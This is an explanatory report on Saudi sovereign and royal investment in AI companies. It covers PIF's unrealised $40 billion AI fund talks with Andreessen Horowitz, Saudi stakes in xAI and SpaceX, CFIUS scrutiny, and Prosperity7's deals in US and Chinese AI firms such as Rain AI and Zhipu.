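# Saudi capital in global AI firms: PIF, Kingdom Holding and Prosperity7

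## The Saudi investors and the proposed $40 billion AI fund

Saudi state and royal investors own stakes in artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the United States and China. The largest is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund. PIF managed just over $900 billion at the end of 2025. Crown Prince and Prime Minister Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, and its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, runs it. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that PIF was planning a $40 billion AI fund, possibly with the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. There is no record that the fund opened, and Saudi money has reached AI companies by other routes.

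### The investors and how they connect

PIF dates from 1971 but became a global investor only after 2015, when it had $150 billion in assets. Most of its growth in recent years came from the government's transfer of 16 percent of Aramco, the state oil company, according to Tim Callen's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* (Arab Gulf States Institute, October 2026). Those shares were worth around $320 billion. Some reports give larger totals for PIF, such as the $1.21 trillion in Arab News' *PIF assets rise 5% to $1.21tn, net profit more than doubles* (2026). That balance-sheet figure includes the assets of banks and other companies PIF controls, so it overstates what PIF has to invest.

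Two PIF subsidiaries are active in AI. Sanabil, the venture arm, backs venture capital firms and buys shares in startups directly. PIF describes HUMAIN, which the crown prince launched in May 2025, as a developer of AI models, infrastructure and applications, with Aramco as a minority partner. HUMAIN has also bought into other AI companies, including Elon Musk's xAI. PIF itself lists a holding in SenseTime, a Chinese AI software company.

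Prosperity7 is a $3 billion fund within Aramco Ventures, the venture arm of the state oil company Aramco. It invests Aramco's money outside energy. The fund is also closely linked to PIF, because PIF owns part of Aramco, the government owns most of the rest, and Al-Rumayyan became Aramco's chairman in 2019.

Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a member of the royal family, controls Kingdom Holding, which is listed on the Saudi stock exchange. Unlike PIF and Prosperity7, it does not invest state money. PIF, the state's fund, owns a minority stake in the company and so shares in whatever its investments earn.

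Saudi investors buy technology shares partly to diversify. Vision 2030, the crown prince's economic program, aims to make the kingdom less dependent on oil revenue, and a fund that holds a large block of Aramco has an obvious reason to own other assets. Saudi investors also want to bring the technology home. The Information reported that they encourage the startups they back to open offices in the kingdom or sign deals with local companies, because the government wants home-grown versions of AI. In February 2024 Al-Rumayyan pitched the country as "an AI hub outside of the US," in a remark quoted by TIME, and pointed to its capital and energy. Investors who want to bring AI to the kingdom may care as much about access to a company's engineers and chips as about its share price.

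### What a stake buys

An investor's access to a company depends heavily on the legal form of its stake. A limited partner puts money into a fund run by a general partner, who picks the companies, votes the shares and takes any board seats. The limited partner receives reports on the fund and a share of the proceeds. Large limited partners often negotiate extras, such as a place on an advisory committee or the option to invest alongside the fund in particular deals. Without these, a limited partner in a venture fund has no direct access to the startups the fund owns.

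An investor with a direct minority stake owns shares in the company itself. It can usually vote those shares, but a stake of one or two percent gives it little influence, and founders often hold a special class of shares with many more votes. Any further rights have to come from the contract. Information rights oblige the company to send the investor its accounts, budgets and sometimes other information. A board seat gives the investor much more influence, because directors see confidential plans and vote on the choice of chief executive, fundraising and large deals. Directors owe their legal duty to the company, whoever nominated them. PIF has invested both indirectly and directly. It was a limited partner in the first Vision Fund of the Japanese group SoftBank, and its $3.5 billion purchase of Uber shares in 2016 put Al-Rumayyan on Uber's board.

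US law draws similar lines. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. Since a 2018 law widened its powers, it also reviews some minority stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These are stakes that give the investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology or data. CFIUS can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or force the investor to sell. CFIUS generally can't review a foreign limited partner's investment if the partner has none of those rights and Americans manage the fund. A fund run by a Californian general partner could therefore have let PIF invest billions in US AI companies fairly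 smoothly, depending on how much say PIF kept.

### The 2024 talks

The New York Times published its report on March 19, 2024, citing three people briefed on the plans. PIF officials had discussed a partnership with Andreessen Horowitz and other financiers, and Andreessen Horowitz had talked with Al-Rumayyan about whether the firm might open an office in Riyadh. *Saudi Arabia to create $40bn AI fund* (Bhat, 2024) summarized the rest of the report a day later. The Saudis expected to start the fund in the second half of 2024. They were interested in chip makers and data centers, and had considered having PIF start its own AI companies. The newspaper's sources warned that the plans could change.

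Two people with knowledge of the talks then confirmed to CNBC that PIF and Andreessen Horowitz had been discussing the idea for months, but stressed that nothing was final, according to a repost of CNBC's *Saudi Arabia reportedly in talks with VC firms like Andreessen Horowitz*. Unlike the newspaper's sources, they were not aware of any other party to the talks. Neither PIF nor Andreessen Horowitz replied to CNBC at the time. A separate source told The Information only that the Saudi government had "considered" such a fund.

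Three outlets cited people who confirmed the talks, which is decent evidence that they took place but much weaker evidence of an agreement. The two sides were still discussing what role Andreessen Horowitz would play and how the fund would work, and those terms would have determined PIF's influence. PIF could have been a limited partner with a very large investment, or something closer to a co-manager with a say in which companies got funded.

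The $40 billion fund would have been larger than everything its proposed partner, Andreessen Horowitz, already managed. According to CNBC, the firm had about $35 billion under management at the time and nearly 100 AI-related startups in its portfolio.

PIF had entrusted a sum of that size to an outside manager once before, when it committed $45 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund. That fund raised nearly $100 billion and invested it in many kinds of technology companies. The Information's source compared the new plan with that commitment. The commitment dated from a period when, according to The Information, Silicon Valley saw the kingdom as a bottomless source of oil money that venture capitalists invested on its behalf. Saudi officials were trying to leave that period behind. While the megafund was under discussion, Sanabil's deputy chief investment officer told an invitation-only gathering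 in Los Angeles that his firm now concentrated on direct stakes in startups.

PIF and Andreessen Horowitz already had ties. In early April 2023, Sanabil put up a web page naming some of its investments, which Peterson and Clark first reported in *Saudi Arabia Discloses Ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Dozens of Other Venture Funds*. The page listed 18 startups and almost 40 venture and growth funds, including Andreessen Horowitz (Gordon, 2023), but gave no amounts. The week before, the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had spoken in Miami at a conference of the Future Investment Initiative Institute, a nonprofit that PIF founded. In 2018, Andreessen was on the list of advisers to Neom, PIF's desert megacity, and he declined to comment when others on the list withdrew over the Khashoggi affair (Fortune, 2023).

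### What became of the plan

The second half of 2024 passed, and no launch is on record. Neither PIF nor Andreessen Horowitz has publicly announced the fund, and there is no public explanation of what happened to the talks. When PIF (2026) announced its strategy for 2026 to 2030, it did not list a fund with Andreessen Horowitz among its achievements under earlier strategies. PIF's directory of its major technology holdings, updated in May 2026, does not include one either. The directory is only a selection, so the omission proves little by itself, but it would be strange to leave out a $40 billion fund.

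Some later articles describe the fund as real. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, presents it as a new announcement and dates it to President Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025. But the amount and the partner match the 2024 report, which the article is most likely repeating. Neither PIF nor Andreessen Horowitz has confirmed the story.

PIF did invest in AI and related industries in these years, mainly through companies it owns. Alat, its manufacturing and electronics subsidiary, planned to invest $100 billion in technology by 2030, according to *Building an AI Oasis*. But that plan covers technology broadly and was already under way during the talks with Andreessen Horowitz. HUMAIN is closer to the proposal, since one idea in the New York Times report was for PIF to start AI companies itself, and PIF had HUMAIN about fourteen months later.

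PIF also considered investing directly in the leading US labs. In 2025 OpenAI talked to PIF about joining its $40 billion funding round, Muppidi reported, citing two people familiar with the fundraising. The talks involved at least hundreds of millions of dollars per investor. Muppidi reads this as a return to direct investment after years of backing startups through dozens of US venture funds.

Andreessen Horowitz later raised a fund with some of the same targets. *Andreessen Horowitz Raised a $1.1 Billion Machine Age Fund for AI Hardware* (2026) reports that the firm announced $1.1 billion for AI hardware, including chips and data centers, in August 2026 and did not disclose the fund's investors. No public information connects that fund to PIF, and it is less than 3 percent of the size of the $40 billion fund discussed in 2024.

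Most likely, the partnership lapsed and HUMAIN took over part of its purpose. This is an inference from what PIF did next, since neither side has said what happened.

### How much PIF can still invest abroad

A second attempt at such a fund would face tighter limits on foreign investment. In April 2026 PIF's board approved its new five-year strategy, under which about 80 percent of the portfolio will be in Saudi Arabia and 20 percent abroad, down from a peak of 30 percent, as The National (2026) reported. PIF's announcement does not give that split, but refers to investing "with agility in both local and international markets."

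PIF had already made most of the cut. At the end of 2025, it held 663 billion riyals (about $177 billion) abroad and 2.57 trillion riyals at home, according to *كيف توزعت استثمارات PIF السعودي بنهاية 2025؟*, a breakdown of the fund's annual report by the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. Foreign holdings were just under 20 percent of the total, including the cash reserve. That share had fallen for three years before rising slightly in 2025. In Arab News' *PIF’s next 5 years* (2026), PIF's finance chief similarly put around 75 percent of assets inside the kingdom.

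The target therefore works as a ceiling, and PIF is already close to it. A fifth of a $906 billion portfolio is about $181 billion, which leaves roughly $4 billion of room at the 2025 level. To add $40 billion abroad and stay within the 20 percent, PIF would have to sell other foreign assets or grow the whole portfolio by nearly $180 billion. These figures are rough because a fund of that kind would spend its money over several years, and some of it might have gone into Saudi data centers. Al-Rumayyan told a conference in Rome in June 2026 that PIF's foreign investments would keep growing in absolute value, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Public Investment Fund Shifts 2030 Strategy to Bring the World Back*. If their share is fixed, the whole portfolio would have to grow too.

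Callen calculates that PIF's assets fell by 1 percent in 2025 and that it returned −4.4 percent, largely because Saudi shares did badly. PIF's own long-run figures fit that estimate. In April 2026 it claimed an annualized return of over 7 percent since 2017, while the annual report it published in August gave 5.8 percent, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). If the April figure ran only to the end of 2024, one year at about −4.4 percent would account for the drop. PIF is not short of income, since its net profit more than doubled in 2025, to $17 billion. But the large asset transfers from the government have stopped, Callen writes, and PIF increasingly pays for new investments with debt.

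The government is in a weak position to help. Before the war with Iran began in late February, it forecast a 2026 budget deficit of $44 billion, slightly more than the proposed AI fund. The war strained state finances across the Gulf, though the law firm Steptoe notes that Al-Rumayyan has said PIF was reassessing its priorities before it began. The US-listed holdings in PIF's US filings also fell during 2025, from $27 billion in shares of 62 companies to $13 billion in shares of five. Callen cautions that PIF may have moved some of those shares to other companies it owns, which would remove them from the filings without a sale.

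None of this rules out further stakes in foreign AI companies. In the public version of its strategy, PIF (2026) promises to keep making "high-conviction" investments abroad and names disruptive technologies as one theme. It also places HUMAIN in its domestic portfolio, among companies in advanced manufacturing and innovation, even though HUMAIN has bought shares in an American AI lab. If PIF counts HUMAIN as a Saudi asset regardless of what it owns, the 20 percent ceiling may do little to limit the kind of investment the Andreessen Horowitz fund would have made.

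## Saudi stakes in xAI and SpaceX

HUMAIN bought into xAI, the American lab that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and the maker of the Grok chatbot. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite internet business, took over xAI in February 2026, so stakes in xAI became stakes in SpaceX. SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June. The known Saudi holders are PIF, HUMAIN, Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed himself. Together they own a little under 2 percent of SpaceX, worth more than $30 billion in mid-November, and have about 0.4 percent of the votes.

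### Kingdom Holding's path from Twitter to SpaceX

Kingdom Holding's stake began with Twitter shares that it and Prince Alwaleed bought in 2011. When Musk took Twitter private in 2022 for $44 billion, most shareholders had to accept cash. The prince instead rolled his equity over into Musk's private company, alongside investors such as Larry Ellison (Nair, 2026, *SpaceX surge further boosts Saudi billionaire prince’s fortune*).

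In 2024 Kingdom Holding also invested directly in xAI, putting about $400 million into the Series B round and about the same into the Series C later that year. Two mergers then combined its holdings. xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its listing. In May SpaceX split each of its shares into five. It then sold new shares to the public at $135 each, and trading began on June 12. After these transactions, Kingdom Holding held 42.4 million of SpaceX's Class A shares, the class that trades publicly.

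Accounts of the original Twitter investment give very different sums. Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026) gives the lowest, $300 million, which is what the prince and Kingdom Holding jointly paid for their shares in 2011. They roughly doubled their holding in 2015, so they spent more than that in total. The other common figure, about $1.9 billion, is the value of their nearly 35 million shares at Musk's 2022 offer price of $54.20. They kept those shares instead of selling them, and invested no new money at that point.

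None of these figures covers only Kingdom Holding's spending on Twitter. Kingdom Holding disclosed that the prince also owns SpaceX shares independently of the company, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding says SpaceX stake could be worth nearly $6bn after IPO*. Nair puts his personal holding at about 0.29 percent of SpaceX before the listing, compared with 0.34 percent for Kingdom Holding. Comparing the total spent on Twitter with Kingdom Holding's 42.4 million shares would therefore understate the company's return.

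### What Kingdom Holding's stake is worth

| Date | SpaceX share price | Value of 42.4 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2026 | about $105 (implied) | $4.47 billion |
| June 12, 2026 (first close) | $160.95 | $6.83 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $170.86 | $7.25 billion |
| November 17, 2026 | $141.70 | about $6.0 billion |

The March figure is the value in Kingdom Holding's accounts and corresponds to a $1.25 trillion valuation of SpaceX. By the close of the first day of trading, the stake was worth about $2.4 billion (53 percent) more. Only about $1.1 billion of that increase came that day, when the share price rose 19 percent from the $135 offer price. By mid-November the stake had fallen about $1.2 billion from its June 30 value but was still worth about a third more than in March.

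In its *2025 Earnings Release* (2026), Kingdom Holding reported an even larger gain for 2025. It attributed 11.6 billion riyals ($3.1 billion) to the latest xAI–SpaceX funding round and said the value of its investment had more than tripled. Subtracting that gain from the value at the end of 2025 leaves about $1.4 billion for the end of 2024.

The gain is unrealized, so Kingdom Holding has not received cash for it. The company classes the shares as "fair value through other comprehensive income." At each reporting date it revalues them and records the change in a reserve within shareholders' equity rather than in net profit. In the results for the first half of 2026, the SpaceX stake gained 10.4 billion riyals and shareholders' equity grew 17 percent, but net profit fell 28 percent to 602 million riyals, according to Kingdom Holding's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026).

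Under international accounting rules, gains on shares in this class stay out of net profit even after a sale. Dividends count as profit, but SpaceX doesn't expect to pay any in the foreseeable future. The listing made the valuation more reliable, because Kingdom Holding can now use a quoted market price instead of an estimate based on private deals.

On June 14, the first Saudi trading day after SpaceX's listing, Kingdom Holding's shares rose as much as 5 percent before closing down 6.4 percent. Al-Eqtisadiah's *سبيس إكس" يصعد .. و"المملكة القابضة" يهبط 6% تحت ضغط سؤال التسييل* (2026) links the reversal to a company statement about restrictions on selling the stake and its long-term view of the investment. The shares had risen about 78 percent since the first signs in February of a SpaceX listing, so some investors may simply have been taking profits.

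Restrictions of this kind, known as lock-ups, stop early investors from selling all at once after a listing. SpaceX's standard lock-up lasts 180 days, with staged releases:

- 20 percent of a holder's shares after the second-quarter results, and another 10 percent if the share price was high enough.
- 7 percent on each of five dates between the 70th and 135th days.
- 28 percent after the third-quarter results.
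- The rest around December 8, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026).

If Kingdom Holding is on this schedule, it could have sold at least 83 percent of its stake by late November. Some other investors agreed to a longer lock-up, into the second half of 2027. Kingdom Holding still had all 42.4 million shares on June 30. Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave* dates the first release to August 6, so the June holding is little evidence of Kingdom Holding's intentions. The November value in the table is calculated as if it has sold no shares since June 30.

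### HUMAIN's $3 billion

HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, in a $20 billion funding round. It said at the time that the investment gave it a significant minority stake, which would convert into SpaceX shares. SpaceX's takeover valued xAI at $250 billion, so $3 billion was a little over 1 percent of the lab's value.

If HUMAIN's stake was still worth $3 billion when it converted into SpaceX shares, HUMAIN received roughly 28 million of them, or 0.2 percent of the company. This estimate uses a price of about $105 per share, which Kingdom Holding's March valuation implies after adjusting for the split. SpaceX also reported buying back Class A shares after March at an average of $105.32. Those 28 million shares would have been worth about $4 billion on November 17.

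HUMAIN's investment is the clearest case of Saudi state money going to a US frontier lab, because xAI itself raised the money to fund its work. In November 2025, before the investment, the two companies also announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, which is a better fit for the kingdom's aim of bringing AI home than a 1 percent shareholding. The announcement doesn't show that the investment and the data center were conditional on each other.

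### PIF's shares

PIF's holding is much larger. Ehsan's *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (2026) reports that the fund owned 154.1 million Class A SpaceX shares, worth $23.25 billion, on September 30. It draws on PIF's Form 13F, a quarterly filing in which large investors disclose their US-listed shares. Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026) gives the same value. By November 17 the stake's value had fallen to about $21.8 billion.

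SpaceX made up 80 percent of the US shares in the filing, but that figure overstates PIF's dependence on the company. A 13F leaves out private companies and foreign shares, and $23.25 billion is only about 2.6 percent of PIF's total assets. The percentage rose from 69.5 in June because PIF and two partners took the video game company Electronic Arts private in August, which removed a $5 billion holding from the filing. PIF reported the same number of SpaceX shares both times.

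How PIF obtained the SpaceX shares is unconfirmed, and its filings don't resolve this because they would not have included SpaceX shares before the company was listed. Ehsan notes that PIF reportedly owned just under 1 percent of SpaceX before the listing and discussed becoming an anchor investor, one that commits early to buying a large block of the shares on offer. The investment under discussion was reportedly $5 billion. On June 10, people familiar with the matter said PIF had ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). PIF may have received fewer shares than it ordered, as investors in popular listings often do.

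These reports are consistent with the later filings. SpaceX had about 12.5 billion shares before the offering, so a stake of just under 1 percent would have been at most 125 million shares. That stake doesn't account for at least 29 million of PIF's shares, which would have cost about $3.9 billion at the offer price, well within the range of the reported order.

But HUMAIN's estimated 28 million shares would explain the gap almost as well. An investment manager's 13F can include shares held by companies it controls, and PIF owns HUMAIN. The public figures therefore don't show whether PIF bought several billion dollars of shares in the offering, or bought few or none and reported HUMAIN's shares as part of its own total.

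### The combined stake and its votes

This uncertainty affects the Saudi total, since adding HUMAIN's shares to PIF's could count them twice. The table below uses 13.58 billion SpaceX shares outstanding, Ehsan's figure for November. The prince's share count is an estimate based on his reported 0.29 percent stake before the listing.

| Holder | Shares | Share of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| PIF | 154.1 million | 1.14% |
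| Kingdom Holding | 42.4 million | 0.31% |
| Prince Alwaleed, personally | about 36 million | 0.27% |
| HUMAIN, if PIF's figure excludes it | about 28 million | 0.21% |
| **Total** | **233 to 261 million** | **1.7% to 1.9%** |

At the November 17 price, the total was worth between $33 billion and $37 billion. PIF's minority stake in Kingdom Holding does not add to this total, because the table already includes all the shares Kingdom Holding owns. The state holds between 1.1 and 1.3 percent of SpaceX through PIF and HUMAIN.

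The Saudi holders' voting power is much smaller than their economic stake. Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten, and Musk owns the great majority of the Class B shares. SpaceX calculated that after the offering, all Class A shares would have 11.5 percent of the votes, even though they make up more than half of the company's stock, and Musk would have 82.4 percent. The Saudi holders together have about 0.4 percent of the votes, assuming that the prince's shares are also Class A.

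Even a much larger Class A stake would give the Saudi investors little control. Class B holders alone elect 51 percent of the directors, and Musk's overall majority lets him choose the rest. Removing him as chief executive or chairman requires a majority of the Class B votes, and he holds most of them. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, complained to SpaceX before the listing that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in how the company is run.

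None of the directors listed in the June prospectus was a Saudi representative, although some other outside investors have board seats. One director, Antonio Gracias, founded the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, whose funds own about 503 million shares, roughly twice the Saudi total. Valor also leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion.

SpaceX disclosed few special rights for its earlier investors. A 2020 agreement lets some of them require the company to register their shares with US regulators, which makes the shares easier to sell. SpaceX named Google and Valor among the parties but no Saudi investor. However, the rights cover about 12.2 billion shares, nearly all those that existed before the offering, so the Saudi holders probably have these rights too. The rights don't give investors a say in the business or access to its technology.

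The prospectus is less informative about commercial ties. SpaceX had to describe its dealings with directors, executives and shareholders who own more than 5 percent of a class of its stock, and the Saudi holders are all well below that level. SpaceX could therefore have left a contract with HUMAIN or PIF out of that part of the prospectus without breaking the rules.

### How much of this is AI money

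The Saudi shares are also an investment in rockets and in Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In the February takeover, xAI, including the social network X, accounted for $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation, or one fifth. The market value of the shares therefore does not show how much money Saudi investors have invested in AI.

Saudi investors are known to have put about $3.8 billion into xAI, with $3 billion from HUMAIN and about $800 million from Kingdom Holding. Their shares are now worth at least $33 billion. Most of the difference comes from rising share prices, the earlier Twitter investment and PIF's stake in SpaceX from before the listing. If PIF bought shares in the offering, some of that money may also have gone to AI, because SpaceX planned to spend the proceeds on AI computing as well as on rockets and satellites.

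### Scrutiny in Washington

US politicians began questioning Saudi money in Musk's companies when the Saudi stake was still in Twitter. In October 2022, days after Musk completed the takeover, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut asked CFIUS to investigate the stake's national security implications. The following month President Biden said that Musk's relationships with other countries were "worthy of being looked at." The main worries were Saudi influence over a platform for political speech and Saudi access to its users' private data. In August 2022, a US jury had convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the lack of a public announcement doesn't show whether it reviewed the stake.

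SpaceX raises different concerns, because it launches military satellites and now trains frontier AI models. The Saudi shareholdings in the listed company are weak grounds for intervention, since they are small and come with no known board seat or access to technical information. HUMAIN's original purchase is a more plausible subject for review, because a state-owned company bought shares directly from a private AI lab. CFIUS's authority would have depended on whether the contract gave HUMAIN an observer seat or access to non-public technical information. Investors usually lose such contractual rights when a company lists, but HUMAIN could have used any it had before then.

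## Prosperity7's investments in US and Chinese AI companies

CFIUS has reportedly acted against one Saudi investor in American AI, Prosperity7, the venture fund that invests Aramco's money outside energy. In 2023 it made the fund sell its shares in a California chip startup. In 2024 Prosperity7 invested in Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of large language models. The fund's investments are far smaller than HUMAIN's or PIF's, but it has backed AI companies in both the US and China for years, so its record is the best available evidence on whether Saudi investors are hedging between the two countries.

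### How the fund invests

Aramco publicly launched Prosperity7 in 2022 at a technology conference in Riyadh. It was then a $1 billion fund and had already been operating for more than a year, according to Unlock Blockchain. Aramco presented it as a financial investor that seeks returns whether or not a startup's product is useful to an oil company. Aramco Ventures backs startups with useful products through a separate fund, which stood at $500 million before 2024, according to AAP's *Aramco expands global venture capital program with $4bn funds injection*.

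In January 2024, Aramco allocated another $4 billion to Aramco Ventures, raising the total from $3 billion to $7 billion for 2024 to 2027 (Aramco, 2024). Prosperity7 has since described itself as a $3 billion fund, so it probably received about half of the new money. The $3 billion is the amount Aramco has set aside, and the fund may have spent much less.

Aramco is Prosperity7's only limited partner, according to the investor database Altss. Unlike most venture firms, the firm doesn't have to raise a new fund from investors every few years, so it can wait longer for a return. It has two offices each in Saudi Arabia, China (Beijing and Shanghai) and the United States (New York and Palo Alto).

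Fundable's database entry *Prosperity7 Ventures* lists 61 investments, 24 of them as lead investor. If the fund had spent all $3 billion, it would have averaged just under $50 million per investment. This average is a useful check on press reports, which often give the size of a whole funding round and can lead readers to assume that Prosperity7 paid most of it.

### The forced sale of Rain AI

Prosperity7 led Rain AI's $25 million funding round in February 2022, according to Clarke in *CFIUS review leads to AI startup losing Saudi backing*. Rain designed chips inspired by the brain, which were meant to use less power by moving data to and from memory less often. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early investor.

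The sale became public in November 2023. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported that CFIUS had reviewed the investment and, at some point in the previous year, told Prosperity7 to unwind it. Bloomberg's sources for the claim that CFIUS forced the sale were anonymous. The data company PitchBook identified the buyer as Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. Neither Rain nor Prosperity7 replied to Bloomberg, and CFIUS declined to discuss the case.

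No published presidential order to sell mentions Rain, so Prosperity7 probably agreed to sell after CFIUS made its view clear, which is how most forced exits happen. Prosperity7 had probably invested without CFIUS clearance, because the committee rarely reopens deals it has approved.

Prosperity7 almost certainly held a minority stake, though its size is not public. CFIUS could still object if the stake came with a board seat or access to technical information, and the lead investor in an early round usually negotiates such rights. Rain was also developing AI chips while the US government was trying to keep the most advanced ones out of China, where Prosperity7 had staff in Beijing and Shanghai.

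Bloomberg links the case to growing US suspicion of Gulf funds with close ties to China. That suspicion is a plausible motive, but Bloomberg's sources didn't give CFIUS's reasons. The terms of Prosperity7's investment are unknown, so it is unclear whether the fund could have kept its shares by giving up some rights. No one has disclosed what Grep VC paid, or whether Prosperity7 received technical information before it sold its shares.

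The amount of money seems to have mattered little. CFIUS reportedly undid Prosperity7's investment in a $25 million round, while HUMAIN's $3 billion purchase of xAI shares went through in 2026. But the two cases also fell under different administrations, and HUMAIN bought about 1 percent of a large company, while Prosperity7 was the lead investor in a very small one.

### What Prosperity7 paid for Zhipu

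Zhipu, founded in 2019 and closely linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing, develops the GLM family of models. On May 31, 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* reported that Prosperity7 had joined a funding round that valued Zhipu at about $3 billion. Prosperity7 became the first known foreign firm to back a major Chinese generative AI company. The Financial Times broke the story, and its sources described Prosperity7 as a minority investor, as Zawya noted. Zhipu declined to comment, according to Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu*.

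Some later summaries, including one by the market research service SPEEDA Edge, attribute the whole $400 million round to Prosperity7. An investment of that size would have used 40 percent of the fund before Aramco enlarged it in 2024.

Zhipu disclosed the actual amount when it prepared to list in Hong Kong. P7 China Holdings, a Guernsey company wholly owned by Aramco Ventures, paid 213 million yuan (about $30 million), or 7.5 percent of the reported $400 million.

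The disclosures also cast doubt on the other figures in the press reports. Prosperity7 bought its shares in a round that Zhipu completed in November 2024. That round raised 1.36 billion yuan (about $190 million) and valued Zhipu at 13.4 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion), including the new money. That round and the previous one together raised only about $360 million. Zhipu did not reach a valuation near $3 billion until its next round, which began in December 2024. The reports from May may have described terms that Zhipu was still negotiating, or combined several rounds, but Prosperity7 invested at a much lower valuation than they suggested.

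Prosperity7, which invests Saudi state money, was the second-largest investor in that round, after the Chinese payments company Ant Group. A fund controlled by the Beijing city government put in 200 million yuan at the same time, nearly as much as Prosperity7.

### Zhipu since the investment

On January 16, 2025, about two months after the round closed, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a license to obtain certain American goods, software and technology. The list doesn't bar foreigners from owning shares in them, so Prosperity7 could keep its stake.

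Zhipu was still on the list in late 2025. In a draft prospectus filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange, it told investors that being on the list had not materially harmed its business because it did not rely on the restricted items. Zhipu made this assessment while trying to sell shares, and it assumed that the US would not tighten the rules.

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026 and raised about HK$4.35 billion (about $560 million), according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. Prosperity7 owned 4.95 million shares, or 1.23 percent of the company before the listing and 1.13 percent after. At the offer price of HK$116.20, the shares were worth about $74 million.

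The share price then rose more than tenfold. In July Zhipu offered investors 19.8 million new shares at between HK$1,588 and HK$1,698 each, according to The Standard (2026). At the lower price, Prosperity7's stake was worth about $1 billion, more than 30 times what it had paid and a third of the fund's stated size. If Zhipu sold all the new shares, Prosperity7 now owns slightly less than 1.1 percent of the company.

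Prosperity7 cannot sell any of its Zhipu shares until January 2027 because Chinese law bars everyone who held shares before the listing from selling for 12 months.

The investment may also have given Prosperity7 some access to the company. Zhipu gave its early investors rights that included receiving company information and nominating directors, but the summary of those rights does not list each investor's rights separately. Legend Capital, a Chinese venture firm whose funds owned nearly 7 percent of Zhipu, placed a director on the board, but there is no record of Prosperity7 doing so. These special rights ended when Zhipu listed, and Prosperity7 now has roughly the same access as any other small shareholder.

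### Later AI investments

Prosperity7 kept investing in American AI companies after the Rain case. The table lists its main AI deals with known terms. Round sizes include money from all investors.

| Company | Country and business | Date | Whole round | Prosperity7's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain AI | US, AI chips | February 2022 | $25 million | Lead; later sold its stake |
| Zhipu AI | China, language models | November 2024 | about $190 million | Minority investor, about $30 million |
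| Together AI | US, cloud computing for AI | February 2025 | $305 million | Co-lead |
| Spirit AI | China, robots | Spring 2025 | about $73 million | Lead |
| TensorWave | US, cloud computing for AI | May 2025 | $100 million | Participant |
| Upscale AI | US, networking chips for AI | January 2026 | $200 million | Participant |

Together AI rents out computing power and hosts openly available models that customers can run or adapt. It said that the venture firm General Catalyst led its funding round and Prosperity7 co-led it. TensorWave offers a similar computing service built on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. AMD's venture arm and the investment firm Magnetar led TensorWave's round. Upscale AI designs equipment that connects AI chips to one another inside data centers.

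The American companies in the table supply computing. None of them is a frontier lab, so a stake in them wouldn't give Prosperity7 access to the most capable American models. It could help with Saudi Arabia's plans for data centers, although an investment doesn't by itself commit a company to build or sell anything there.

Spirit AI, based in Hangzhou, develops humanoid robots and the models that control them. Fundable also lists Sarvam AI, an Indian company that trains models for India's languages, but doesn't give the date or terms of the investment.

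Prosperity7 evidently could still invest in American AI companies, including chip companies, after the Rain case. Later startups may have offered it fewer rights, or cleared their deals with CFIUS first. Neither the contracts nor any CFIUS decisions on these deals are public.

### Is Prosperity7 hedging between the US and China?

The FounderLodge profile *Prosperity7 Ventures*, apparently written by the fund itself, says the fund has "a large focus on China ..." and that China is well placed to lead in AI, robotics and several other technologies. The profile is undated, but it appears above a list of deals from October 2023, so it may describe an older policy.

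The fund's holdings roughly fit that description. Fundable highlights 14 companies from the fund's 61 investments, counting Spirit AI once although it appears under both its English and Chinese names. Seven have their headquarters in the United States, five in China, one in India and one in Britain. Four of the five Chinese companies work on robotics, and Zhipu is the only one whose main business is general-purpose language models. This selection could be misleading, and it doesn't show how much money went to each country.

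An even split between US and Chinese investments could have a commercial or a political motive. A venture fund seeking the best returns in AI would look at both countries because most of the leading companies are there. Saudi Arabia could also be hedging politically, by keeping a position in Chinese AI in case Washington cuts off American technology. Prosperity7's profile supports the commercial explanation and doesn't mention the political one.

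Prosperity7 bought its shares in Zhipu, a Chinese model developer, despite already strong US pressure on Gulf investors to limit their Chinese ties. The Rain case was a year old by then, and in May 2024 the head of Alat, PIF's electronics subsidiary, had said publicly that his company would divest from China if the United States asked it to.

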